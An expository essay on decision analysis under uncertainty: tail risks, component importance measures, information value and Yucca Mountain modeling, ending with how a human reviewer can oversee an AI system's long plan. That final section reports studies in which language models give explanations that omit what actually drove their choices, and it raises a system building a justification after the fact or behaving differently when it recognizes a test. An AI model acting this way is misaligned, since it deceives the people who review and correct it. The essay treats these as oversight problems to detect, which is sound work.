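William Nordhaus, another economist who works on climate change, accepted that extreme events can matter enormously but doubted that the theorem's conditions hold. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he proposed a practical test. Suppose officials are deciding how far from a fault line to allow building. They find the best distance for earthquakes that occur at least once in 100 years, then repeat the analysis for rarer ones. They can stop once the best distance settles down,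 but if it keeps growing, from 100 meters to 200, 400 and 1,000, no cutoff for rarity is safe.

The county can apply the same test to its heavy-tailed contamination cost. The table counts any cost above a limit as equal to the limit.

| Limit on the cost | A's advantage, tail index 1.5 | A's advantage, tail index 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $0.5 million | –$3.2 million |
| $20 billion | –$1.2 million | –$12.4 million |
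| $200 billion | –$1.7 million | –$21.6 million |
| None | –$2 million | Unlimited loss |

With a tail index of 1.5, the county would choose the wrong plant at the $2 billion limit, but the estimated advantage settles as the limit rises. With a tail index of 1, the estimate never settles, yet the county would choose B at every limit. An unstable estimate of the advantage therefore doesn't always make the choice unstable.

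Nordhaus then looked for such heavy tails in economic history, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He measured falls in output per person over ten-year periods and found falls of more than 50 percent in 1.1 percent of the observations. He estimated a tail index of about 4.2 for all the disasters and about 2.3 for the largest. Taking 3 as a representative figure, he concluded that the theorem would require a risk aversion of at least 4, which is higher than economists usually observe and higher than the 2 used in Weitzman's examples.

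The margin is probably smaller than that. If the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c is proportional to cᵏ, where k is the tail index, the probability density is proportional to cᵏ⁻¹. The average value of an extra dollar then becomes infinite once risk aversion reaches k. Nordhaus puts the limit at k + 1, apparently because he uses k as the exponent of the density in his algebra but takes its value from data on the cumulative probability. With the corrected limit, the average becomes infinite at a risk aversion of 3 for a tail index of 3, and at only about 2.3 for the tail index of the largest disasters.

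The historical record may also be a poor guide. A ruined country can still trade with others and receive aid, which would not be possible in a global collapse. Weitzman argued that we can't estimate the chance of an unprecedented event from past frequencies.

Nordhaus also objected to how Weitzman averaged the climate studies. If one survey asks ten people and another asks 10,000, the uncertainty after combining them is close to that of the larger survey, not halfway between the two. Nordhaus used ice-core data to argue that warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide could not exceed about 12°C, which would rule out an infinite expected loss. Weitzman had already answered that a limit on temperature would not be enough, because the damage at such temperatures would still be almost unknown.

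Nordhaus points out that the theorem does not include any policy, and this is his most useful point for choosing between options. A catastrophe matters to a choice only to the extent that the options change its probability or severity. If an asteroid could destroy civilization and nothing could stop it, the expected loss might be unlimited, but it would be the same under every option and so would cancel out, as demand for water does.

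Later work hasn't settled the dispute. Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, ran each of three climate-economy models 100,000 times to estimate the tail index of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Two models had thin tails, but one of them draws its inputs from distributions with fixed upper limits, so its thin tail partly reflects a choice by the modelers. In the third model, one estimate of the index was 3.5 with future welfare discounted at 3 percent a year, but 0.62 at 1 percent, which would mean that the average damage does not exist.

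Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities an adviser should consider. That seems right, because more data would narrow the disagreement over temperature but would not show how far into the tail a decision-maker should look. In the published version of his reply, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

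### Two ways to rank a safeguard

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other hazardous systems deal with rare failures routinely. They break a disaster down into the failures that could cause it, then rank the components by two measures:

- *Fussell–Vesely importance* is the share of the present risk that involves the component's failure.
- *Risk achievement worth* is the risk if the component were certain to fail, divided by the present risk.

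Suppose contamination at plant A can happen in two ways. Polluted river water gets into the supply if a sensor and a laboratory check both miss it. A failed seal on a chemical tank is enough by itself to cause contamination. The chances below are for the life of the plant, and the failures are independent.

| Component | Chance of failure | Fussell–Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
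| Sensor | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| Laboratory check | 9.5% | 95% | 10 |
| Tank seal | 0.1% | 5% | 50 |

The first route has a chance of 0.2 × 0.095 = 1.9 percent and the second 0.1 percent, for a total of 2 percent. The seal ranks last by the first measure and first by the second. For a component that fails with probability p, the two are related by

risk achievement worth = 1 + Fussell–Vesely importance × (1 – p) / p

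When p is very small, the last fraction is very large. A component can therefore contribute little to the present risk because it is so reliable, even though the safety of the whole plant depends on its remaining reliable.

The county can use Fussell–Vesely importance to decide what to improve and risk achievement worth to decide what it must not neglect. A sensor that failed only 15 percent of the time would lower the chance of contamination to about 1.5 percent, enough to make A the better plant again if the sensor cost less than about $0.8 million. A perfect seal would lower the chance only to 1.9 percent. But if the county stopped maintaining the seal, contamination could become almost certain.

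When US nuclear plants sort equipment by its importance to safety, they commonly flag a component if its Fussell–Vesely importance is above 0.5 percent or its risk achievement worth is above 2. Because either is enough, a highly reliable component can be flagged even if it accounts for only a small share of the present risk.

### Information value when failure is rare

Neither measure accounts for what the safeguards cost or what the other options are. In their 2021 paper on reliability, Straub and colleagues use information value to bring these in. Their simplest case is an engineer who must either accept a system as it is or replace it with one that almost never fails. The engineer should replace it if

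chance of failure > cost of replacement / cost of failure

The county's choice has the same form. Building B instead of A gives up $10 million to avoid a possible loss of $600 million. The cost ratio is therefore 1.7 percent, which is the chance of loss at which A and B break even.

Straub and colleagues find that information is worth most when the chance of failure is close to the cost ratio, so that the two options are nearly tied. As the chance of failure moves away from that ratio, the total value of information falls and a few inputs account for more of it. The cost ratio can change which inputs seem to matter, even when the physical system stays the same.

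One example is the foundation of an offshore wind turbine, a steel tube driven 30 meters into the seabed. The chance that the stress in it exceeds a safe limit is about 0.037 percent. The table gives the information value of each of the four inputs as a share of their sum.

| Uncertain input | Replacement costs 0.01% as much as failure | Replacement costs 0.1% as much as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of the largest load | 36% | 36% |
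| Spread of the largest loads | 63% | 28% |
| Soil strength at the surface | 0% | 2% |
| Increase in soil strength with depth | 0% | 34% |

When replacing the foundation is cheap, the engineer plans to do it, so information helps only if it shows that the risk is lower than it seemed. At ten times the cost, the engineer plans to keep the existing foundation, and information helps only if it shows that the risk is higher. Learning how soil strength increases with depth is nearly worthless when replacement is cheap, but among the most valuable things to learn when it is expensive. The estimates are rough, especially in the first column, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

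The analyst can do these calculations for every input with one set of simulation runs, by comparing the input's values in the runs that ended in failure with its values overall. If low soil strength is five times as common among the failures as in general, the chance of failure with low soil strength is five times the average. In a simpler example in the paper, 100 failures were enough for a good estimate of the information value of most inputs. But with a failure chance of 0.037 percent, the analyst would need about 270,000 ordinary random runs to get 100 failures, so Straub and colleagues use a sampling method that moves toward failure in stages.

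Many regulators set a maximum acceptable chance of failure instead of asking for costs to be compared. This can give people a reason to avoid information. An owner whose system is just inside the limit might prefer not to investigate it, because a bad result would force an expensive repair. Straub and colleagues suggest using the regulator's limit as the cost ratio when calculating information values. This removes the problem from the ranking, but the owner still has the same incentive not to investigate.

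### Rare events that a short list must include

A short list of inputs should include a rare event unless experts can confidently rule out a chance high enough to reverse the choice. This break-even chance is the preferred option's advantage without the event, divided by the extra loss the event would cause under that option. If a contamination cost $60 million instead of $600 million, the break-even chance would be 17 percent, and the county could safely leave out an event that its experts put at 2 percent. If it cost $6 billion, the break-even chance would be 0.17 percent, and the experts would need far better evidence than 50 clean records to rule out a chance that high. Risk aversion lowers the break-even chance further.

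The list should also include any loss the decision-maker could not recover from, even if it is equally likely under every option. Such a loss gives no reason to choose plant A over plant B, but the county may want to buy insurance or look for a third option once it knows about the danger.

Some safeguards belong on the list even though they rarely fail. The tank seal accounts for only 5 percent of the contamination risk, but the 2 percent estimate assumes that someone will maintain it for the life of the plant. The county should see that assumption before it approves A, because a later budget cut could make it false.

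For a heavy-tailed loss, the list should include the largest loss the analyst counted and whether a higher limit would change the preferred option. With a tail index of 1.5, the county would build A if its analyst counted losses up to $2 billion, but B if the limit were $20 billion.

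## Errors in the model, the options and the ranges

The county's analyst can add contamination to the model once somebody thinks of it. Until then, contamination has no bar in the tornado diagram, no Sobol' index and no information value, because the analyst gets all of these by running the model. Every other mistake in the model is hidden in the same way. The diagram has a bar for construction cost, but it doesn't show the chance that the cost range is too narrow, that the model lacks an important equation, or that a better plant exists and nobody proposed it.

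### Ranges that are too narrow

Suppose an engineer gives the county a range for A's upkeep that is half as wide as it should be. The bar is then half its proper length, and upkeep's share of the squared swing in A's advantage falls from 4.8 percent to 1.2 percent. A large input's share would fall proportionally less, because the total shrinks along with it. The table shows what happens if the engineer makes the same mistake about construction cost, or if the experts halve every range.

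| | Correct ranges | Construction cost range halved | Every range halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost's share of squared swing | 76% | 44% | 76% |
| Advantage of A if construction cost is high | –$6 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Information value of construction cost | $3 million | $0 | $0 |
| EVPI | $3.75 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |

If every expert is overconfident to the same degree, the bars on the chart all shrink in proportion and the ranking of the inputs is still right. But no bar crosses zero any more, so the county would conclude that no single input can change its choice.

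The overconfidence that Hubbard trains experts to correct can easily be this large. "Managerial Miscalibration" (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) measured it in the 10–90 ranges from more than 13,000 forecasts of the US stock market by financial executives. The true return should have fallen inside 80 percent of these ranges but fell inside 36 percent. If the forecasts were centered correctly and the errors were normally distributed, the ranges needed to be about 2.7 times as wide. Stock returns are unusually hard to predict, so an engineer who has priced many water plants may do better.

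Some analysts move every input up and down by the same percentage instead of asking experts for ranges. In "Model Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty Analysis", health economics guidelines for two professional societies, Briggs and colleagues (2012) accept an arbitrary change of 50 percent as a test of how strongly a model responds to an input, but advise against using it to represent how uncertain the input is.

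Hubbard's lease example shows how much difference this can make. The table compares the experts' ranges with a uniform 20 percent either way.

| Uncertain input | Swing with the experts' ranges | Swing with 20% either way |
|---|---|---|
| Units produced | $480,000 | $240,000 |
| Maintenance savings per unit | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Labor savings per unit | $250,000 | $30,000 |
| Raw materials savings per unit | $150,000 | $60,000 |

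Labor savings drop from joint second to last in the ranking. Their base value is only $3 per unit, so 20 percent of it is 60 cents, although the experts thought the true figure could be anywhere from –$2 to $8. With the uniform range, the analyst also misses that production is the only input that could make the lease unprofitable by itself, because production would have to fall by a third and the analyst tested a fall of only a fifth.

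A threshold is safer to report than a bar when the ranges are doubtful. With the other inputs at their central values, A is better than B unless A's construction cost rises by more than $10 million, whatever range the engineer gave. A county official who later hears of a $20 million overrun at a similar plant can compare it with the threshold without rerunning the model. The threshold still depends on the model's equations and on the two options being compared.

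### How fast water moves through Yucca Mountain

The US government has studied Yucca Mountain, a dry ridge in Nevada, since about 1980 as a place to bury highly radioactive waste. Water could corrode the containers and carry the waste down to an aquifer that people drink from. The Department of Energy built a model, the Total System Performance Assessment, to predict how much radiation would reach those people over thousands of years. Saltelli (2011), in *Sensitivity auditing. Gauging model quality in relation to model use*, counts 286 sub-models in the model.

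One of its most important inputs is the *percolation rate*, the average depth of water that passes down through the rock over the whole area in a year. Saltelli cites it as a case where a wrong range made a sensitivity analysis useless. He gives the range as 0.02 to 1 millimeter per year and suggests that the true figure might be about 3,000.

*Unsaturated flow modeling in performance assessments for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* (Rechard, Birkholzer and colleagues, 2014) describes the water flow figures that analysts used in seven successive assessments. The table gives the first four, in millimeters per year. Some of these are for water entering the ground rather than water reaching the waste.

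| Assessment | Today's climate | Wetter future climates |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 0.1 or 0.5 | 5 or 20 |
| 1991 | Average of 1, exponential distribution | Same distribution |
| 1993 | Average of 0.5, exponential distribution | Average of 10, exponential distribution |
| 1995 | 0.01 to 0.05, or 0.5 to 2 | Up to several times today's rate |

None of these matches Saltelli's range exactly. That range may come from the 1995 assessment, whose analysts ran their flow model using 0.02 and 1 as the middle values of the low and high ranges.

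Later estimates were higher. *Water Flow in the Unsaturated Zone at Yucca Mountain* (Bodvarsson, 2003) put the average at about 5 millimeters per year in the current climate. *Are Arid Regions Always that Appropriate for Waste Disposal* (Tyler, 2020) cites a modeling study that found 5 to 10 millimeters per year, and up to 250 in a few places with thin soil. The 1991 distribution gave only a 0.7 percent chance of an average above 5, and the 1995 ranges for today's climate went no higher than 2. So the ranges seem to have been too low, by a factor of two to five at the top end.

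They can't have been too low by a factor of 3,000. Tyler gives the mountain's average rainfall as about 165 millimeters per year, so 3,000 millimeters per year can't soak through it. Saltelli's figure looks more like a speed. Some researchers concluded that water had traveled 200 to 300 meters down in 50 years or less, which is at least 4,000 to 6,000 millimeters per year. But a trickle can move quickly through a crack without much water passing through the mountain as a whole.

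#### The chlorine-36 dispute

The evidence for fast water came from chlorine-36, a radioactive form of chlorine that nuclear weapons tests released into the air in the 1950s and early 1960s. In the late 1990s, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory analyzed rock from a tunnel at the depth of the planned repository. In 37 of 288 samples, the ratio of chlorine-36 to total chlorine was too high to be natural, so at least some rain had reached that depth since the tests. *Chlorine-36 data at Yucca Mountain* (2003) described the evidence for at least a small amount of fast water as strong.

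The Department of Energy then asked the US Geological Survey to check the result. The Survey's *Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2006) didn't settle the matter. The Survey and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested 34 new samples from around a fault where Los Alamos had found high ratios. The highest ratio was about half the level that indicates bomb fallout. The laboratories also disagreed about rock from one small side tunnel. Livermore's six samples were all well below that level, while Los Alamos's seven had ratios up to seven times that level.

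Traces of tritium, another product of the tests, did suggest some recent water near faults, though the two teams disagreed about how much tritium would show this. According to Tyler, the work stopped in 2006 because the money ran out. He adds that a writer could truthfully say either that the later studies confirmed the fast paths or that they failed to confirm that the paths were widespread.

The importance of a fast path also depends on the value measure. The Las Vegas Sun's *Tainted rocks found* quoted a state hydrologist who said travel times under 1,000 years could disqualify the site under the Department of Energy's guidelines. A crack that carried very little water might make the site fail that test while adding hardly anything to the radiation dose at a well.

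#### What the sensitivity analysis could not have shown

Rechard and colleagues report that percolation was usually important in explaining the uncertainty in the results. So the ranking pointed to the right input, and Saltelli's word "useless" is too strong.

But no ranking from the 1995 assessment could have shown that its percolation ranges were too low, since an input can rank first even when its range ends far short of the true value. The analysts considered rates above 2 millimeters only as part of a wetter future, so they had no results for a mountain already that wet today.

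The equations were a separate problem. In most of their early work, the analysts used a theory in which water stays mainly in the pores of the rock until the rock is nearly saturated. The rock at Yucca Mountain wasn't saturated, so the theory implied that little water was moving, and slowly. Varying the percolation rate within a low range under those equations couldn't reveal that rain might run down cracks past dry rock.

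The analysts knew about this possibility, and in 1991 they also ran a second model, the weeps model, with nearly all the flow in cracks. An analyst can treat the choice between two such models as an uncertain input and draw a bar for it, just as the Diagnostics team drew one for technical success. This is the best available way to include doubts about a mechanism, but it works only if someone can write down the alternative. The weeps model was a set of simple assumptions, not a detailed account of how water moves, so the difference between the two models was only a rough guide to how wrong either might be.

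Discover's *Welcome to Yucca Mountain* describes how scientists changed the model after they got inside the mountain. In the new version, some water arrives within decades, but most hardly moves in 10,000 years. Abe Van Luik, an adviser to the project, told the magazine that the scientists now knew much more but were less certain of the model's results. "All sites are perfect before you start studying them," he said. A narrow spread of results early in a project may mean only that few people have looked for problems.

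### An option that nobody listed

Suppose a third plant, C, would be worth $60 million on average to the county, with the same exposure to demand as A and B. Nobody has proposed it, so the model contains only A and B. The analyst still calculates an EVPI of $3.75 million, but adding C to the options would be worth at least $10 million, because C is worth that much more than A on average.

Refining the analysis would not reveal an option missing from the list. Varying the inputs together, widening their ranges and running more simulations would only improve the comparison of A with B. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the value of choosing better among the listed options, so it doesn't limit how much finding another option could be worth.

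A political decision excluded the alternatives to Yucca Mountain. Discover reports that the government had narrowed its search to a salt bed in Texas, a basalt formation in Washington State and Yucca Mountain. In 1987 Congress ordered scientists to study only Yucca Mountain. After that, an assessment could show whether the site met a safety standard, but not whether one of the others would have been safer. The Swiss repository study, by contrast, compared three sites.

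### Sensitivity auditing

Saltelli and co-authors have proposed *sensitivity auditing* for problems like these. An auditor examines the whole process that produced a model, including who built it, for what purpose and on which assumptions. *From sensitivity analysis to Latinorum* (Saltelli, Hardeman and Saisana, 2013) sets out seven rules for such an audit. "Latinorum" is what a character in Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed* calls the Latin that educated people use to confuse him, and Saltelli and his co-authors think people can use mathematical models to confuse others in the same way.

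The table applies each rule to the county's decision.

| Rule | What an auditor could ask the county |
|---|---|
| Check whether people are using the model as rhetoric | Had officials already settled on plant A when they ordered the model? |
| Hunt for assumptions | Does the cost range assume that the builder will finish on time? |
| Look for inflated or deflated uncertainty | Did the company that hopes to build A supply the range? |
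| Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do | Which figure would an opponent of A attack first, and is A still better without it? |
| Be transparent | Can a resident who prefers B run the model? |
| Do the right sums | Does the county need a plant at all, or could it save enough water by mending leaks? |
| Explore all the assumptions | Did the analyst vary the inputs together? |

Only the last question belongs to ordinary sensitivity analysis. The question about leaks could turn up an option as good as plant C.

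Real models can contain very odd assumptions. Saltelli and his co-authors cite a British transport model that needs the yearly percentage change in the number of people per car up to 2036. In another of their cases, scientists and local residents studying floods together set aside a standard model, built their own, and arrived at a different account of the problem and different solutions. This case is the most useful for the county because people outside the original team supplied options the team had not considered.

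An audit might also have helped at Yucca Mountain. Tyler, who has received funding from both the State of Nevada and the Department of Energy, reports that after record-keeping problems came to light in 2005, the department replaced its model of how much rain enters the ground. The new model drew on soil data from Washington State. Its results were generally higher than earlier estimates, so the modelers adjusted them statistically to bring them closer. A federal review board found no strong technical basis for the adjustment. A tornado diagram would have shown how the result varied with the adjusted figures, but a reader would have had to ask where those figures came from to learn why they agreed with the old ones.

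The case for auditing rests on examples like these. Saltelli and his co-authors don't measure how often an audit changes a decision or leads people to reject a sound model. In one case, analysts listed 30 steps and assumptions behind an estimate of what a nuclear accident would cost, and the people consulted then rejected the model as a basis for policy. The rejection may have been right, but almost any large model has 30 assumptions that someone could question.

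People can also demand an audit to cause delay. Saltelli's 2011 talk quotes a critic of proposed US government rules on risk assessment, which included a requirement for sensitivity analysis. The critic thought the rules' real aim was to slow regulation in the name of transparency. An auditor therefore needs to check whether a plausible alternative to each doubtful assumption would change the choice, which is again a question about thresholds.

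### The decision analysts' reply

Decision analysts can answer that they meant the chart to be one step in a repeated process. In Howard's cycle, if more information is worth its cost, the analyst gathers it and goes through the phases again. In McNamee and Celona's version, the team can also revise the options and the model at the end of each pass. On this view, finding options is the job of the people who frame the decision, and it is unfair to blame sensitivity analysis for missing one.

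The cycle can produce new options. The long bar for construction cost might lead the county to ask for binding bids on plant A before committing, and to build B if the bids are high. That plan is worth up to $3 million more than choosing A outright, less the cost of the delay. But the analyst can find this option because construction cost is already in the model. None of the bars suggests plant C, so repeating the cycle will reveal it only if someone brings in an idea or a fact from outside.

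Yucca Mountain is a good test of the reply because the analysts repeated the cycle so many times. Between 1984 and 2008 they raised the percolation rates, replaced the theory of slow flow through pores, and added parts of the system that earlier models had left out. The design changed too. Tyler describes how engineers added titanium shields over the canisters after scientists realized that heat from the waste could cause corrosive water to drip onto them. These are the corrections that decision analysts say the cycle will produce, though some took more than a decade and required digging a tunnel into the mountain.

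Tyler suggests that if the repository needed such expensive shields, it might have made more sense to look for a simpler site. Congress had ruled that out, so the analysts had no authority to change the site, however often they repeated the analysis.

The county's analyst can show this limit by listing, next to the chart, the options rejected before the modeling began, along with who rejected each one and why. If the list shows that an official rejected plant C because they disliked its location, the county can decide whether avoiding that location is worth $10 million.

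## What follows for summarizing an AI system's plan

Suppose the county gives the whole water project to an AI system. The system returns a plan of 2,000 steps, covering the plant, the pipeline, the contracts and the staffing, and recommends plant A. No official has time to follow all of it, so the system adds a short list of tradeoffs, and one official has to approve or reject the plan using that list. The case for letting her do so has five premises:

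1. The plan amounts to a choice among a few options.
2. A few uncertain inputs settle that choice.
3. The reviewer understands those inputs.
4. The system reports the inputs and their ranges truthfully.
5. Nothing the reviewer would object to lies outside the value measure.

The conclusion is that a short list of tradeoffs lets the reviewer decide well.

Everyday software can meet all five conditions. Holden Karnofsky distinguished AI systems that act from "tools" that only present information, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* gives Google Maps as Karnofsky's main example. A driver sees perhaps three routes and compares them by time and tolls, which she understands. The app's developer has little reason to mislead her, and she can check the map for tunnels if she dislikes them. A plan of 2,000 steps is much harder to present this way.

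### Two thousand steps as a few options

If the county could carry out just 20 of the steps in two ways each, the plan would have more than a million versions. The list can cover only the versions the system compared. That is acceptable when the small choices don't affect the large ones. For example, the county can choose between plants A and B first and pick a pump supplier later, if the same supplier's pumps are cheaper at either plant.

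Small choices can still add up. Suppose each step costs $10,000 more than the best way of doing it. No single step would belong on the list, but together they would waste $20 million, twice plant A's lead over plant B. If the system would waste the same amount on plant B, the loss wouldn't show up in the comparison.

The best reply is that the reviewer can sample the steps. Suppose she has engineers price the alternatives to 100 steps picked at random, and finds an average waste of $10,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000. She can estimate the total waste at $20 million, give or take about $8 million, and reject the plan without understanding the other 1,900 steps.

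Sampling works poorly when the harm is in a few steps. If three of the 2,000 steps are dangerous, a random sample of 100 has only a 14 percent chance of including any of them. The reviewer would have to inspect about 1,260 steps for a 95 percent chance. She might also fail to recognize a dangerous step. *Tools versus agents*, a forum post about AI systems that only suggest plans, points out that a disastrous plan would look like a series of ordinary instructions, such as funding a laboratory or emailing a politician. The post concludes that anyone judging such plans depends on how well the AI summarizes them.

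Eric Drexler's proposal, *the open agency model*, offers a partial answer. Separate AI components propose and evaluate plans, and people choose among them. Other components have to carry out the chosen plan, so its steps must be written in a form those components can read, and people may be able to read it too. The reviewer can then pick any step and ask what it is for. But a reviewer who can read each step may still not know what 2,000 of them will do together.

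### Inputs the reviewer can recognize

The second premise is often roughly true, but it fails when the options are close and many inputs have similar effects, as with the 100 pipeline items. The system can warn the reviewer by adding one line that gives the most that learning all the omitted inputs could be worth. For a list of three pipeline items, the line would read "at most $9.8 million", next to an average advantage of $10 million.

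A system told to name only three inputs could get around the limit by combining inputs. It might merge 40 costs into an index called "delivery risk", just as principal components reduced 121 price changes to two inputs that nobody could look up. The reviewer would understand less from the shorter list.

She can test each input by asking what she would have to observe to know that it had crossed its threshold. For construction cost, she would look for a contractor's bid. If the system can't name a similar observation for delivery risk, it should split the index back into inputs that people can check. Even then, she may need help. Participants in RAND's water-planning workshops thought a three-factor summary was useful but not easy to explain to decision-makers.

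### Comparing a model's explanations with its choices

Current AI systems of this kind are built on language models, which can write a fluent explanation for almost any choice. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what actually affected the choice. They often test faithfulness the way an analyst makes a tornado diagram, by changing one factor, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the answer changes.

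For example, in *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man in 74 percent of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70 percent of trials. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

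For their main experiment, they used 30 questions designed to expose social stereotypes and 30 medical exam questions about a patient. GPT-4o edited each question to remove or swap one fact at a time. The researchers collected 50 answers to each version and measured how much the answers changed, then counted how often the explanations cited each fact as a reason. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures, so a model that cites facts in proportion to their effects scores 1.

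| Model | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With so few questions, the scores are imprecise. The last score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.59, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the models.

In one medical question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted that she was fat and refused food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on the model's answers of any fact in the question, with a score of 0.32, but none of its explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. A reviewer who relied on these explanations could miss the most influential input, which would be the longest bar in a tornado diagram.

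#### Hints that the answer leaves out

Another kind of test includes a misleading hint in the question, such as a note that a professor favors a certain answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) on models that write out their reasoning before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026) reports in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* that the models often failed to mention what had influenced them, with disclosure rates as low as 25 percent.

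Young extended the test to 12 models whose reasoning anyone can read. He gave them 498 questions with six kinds of hint and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. He searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
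| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

More than half the time, someone who read only the answer would have missed an influence visible in the reasoning. The rate varied from 20 percent for one model to 95 percent for another.

These figures probably overstate the problem. A model might have given some of the wrong answers without any hint, and words like "pattern" or "source" can appear in long reasoning for other reasons. Even so, the county should ask for the system's reasoning as well as its summary, and have someone search the reasoning for considerations the summary leaves out.

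#### Naming the factor that mattered most

The experiment closest to the county's situation is in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026). Four small models, including GPT-5-mini, chose between two drugs, policies or software tools. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy, rated low, medium or high. The models also named the attribute that mattered most.

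Freedman and Toni then worked out from many such choices how heavily each model weighed each attribute:

log-odds of choosing the first option = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here dᵢ is the difference between the two options on attribute i, and βᵢ is the weight the model gives that attribute. The attribute that drove the predicted choice is the one whose βᵢdᵢ favors that choice most. The formula predicted the models' choices in new cases 80 percent of the time, so the models were choosing fairly consistently. But the attribute a model named matched the one from the formula only 61 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from naming one of the four at random.

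Many of the mismatches occurred when the top attribute led by only a little. The mismatch rate was 11 percent in the quarter of cases with the largest lead and 42 percent in the quarter with the smallest. Freedman and Toni also examined 314 mismatches by removing attributes from the question. Removing the formula's attribute changed the choice 59 percent of the time, and removing the attribute the model named changed it 36 percent of the time. The named attribute often mattered, so a list of two or three factors would probably be more reliable than a single one.

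#### The case for listening to explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects. A second model saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without the explanation. Their measure is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

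(accuracy with explanation – accuracy without) / (1 – accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70 to 80 percent therefore scores 10/30, or 33 percent. The models scored between 11 and 37 percent, so their explanations contained some information about how they decide.

Most of that information didn't depend on a model's knowledge of itself. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 35.9 percent, and explanations by other companies' models that had given the same answer scored 31.7 percent. A county that doubts its system's explanation could ask a different system to explain the same recommendation and lose little information.

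Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictor models got the second case wrong. The figure for GPT-5.2 was 7.7 percent. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against active intervention. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

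Newer models have come out, and there is some evidence that explanations improve as models grow. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a question so their own answer would change. Each doubling of model size was associated with a 12-point increase in how often the edit worked. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in small models but no clear trend among leading commercial models.

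Training can also help a model report what drives its decisions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, taught GPT-4o to make 100 kinds of choice using random weights for five attributes, without showing it the weights. The weights it later reported correlated at 0.54 with the ones it used. After the researchers trained it on examples of accurate reports, the correlation rose to 0.74 on kinds of choice that weren't in those examples. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a model should mention a factor if and only if changing that factor changes its decision. This definition could serve as a training target for ordinary explanations.

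The models in these experiments had little to gain by misleading anyone. Mayne and colleagues leave open how their results apply to models that have an incentive to hide their reasoning. They also warn that an average score may not provide enough assurance where safety is critical.

#### Putting the reasons in a spreadsheet

The county can avoid much of this problem by requiring the system to build an explicit model, such as a spreadsheet. Anyone can then recalculate the swings and thresholds, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the system's account of them. She still depends on its judgment for the ranges, equations and options.

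The system might also have settled on plant A for some other reason and built the spreadsheet to match. To test this, the county can change the facts it gives the system and ask for a new recommendation. If B becomes better in the spreadsheet once A's construction cost rises by $10 million, the system should usually recommend A after a rise of $8 million and B after a rise of $12 million. If it recommends A both times, something outside the spreadsheet is probably affecting its choice.

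One answer to each version isn't enough. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that removing a comma can change a model's output, and argues that this sensitivity makes existing faithfulness tests unsuitable for these explanations. Repeating each version 50 times, as Matton and colleagues did, would distinguish a real change from a random one, but it wouldn't help if the system recognized the test and behaved differently.

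### Side effects that move no bar

Even with a truthful list, the reviewer might want to veto the plan because of something that isn't on it. Suppose plant A's site includes an old cemetery, and the county would have to move the graves. The plan's value is measured by net present value, which doesn't include how people feel about that. If the system charged plant A $3 million for the disturbance, A's value would fall by $3 million in every run, but the tornado diagram would not gain a bar, because a charge that is certain has no swing. The diagram shows only what is uncertain, so it leaves out consequences that are certain, which people often object to.

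The best reply is to give the reviewer a second list showing what each option would do compared with building nothing. It should include effects that are certain and effects that every option shares, in plain terms such as "moves 200 graves". She can then weigh her objection to an option against that option's advantage. Suppose plant A leads plant B by $10 million but would move the graves. She should choose B if she would give up more than $10 million to leave them alone. If she thinks no sum would justify moving them, the system can remove plant A and rerun the comparison.

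A plan of 2,000 steps has thousands of effects, so the system has to decide which ones to show the reviewer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that people can rarely specify their objectives completely and correctly, and proposes machines that are uncertain about the true objective. Such a system could treat the reviewer's opinion as one more uncertain input and calculate the value of learning it.

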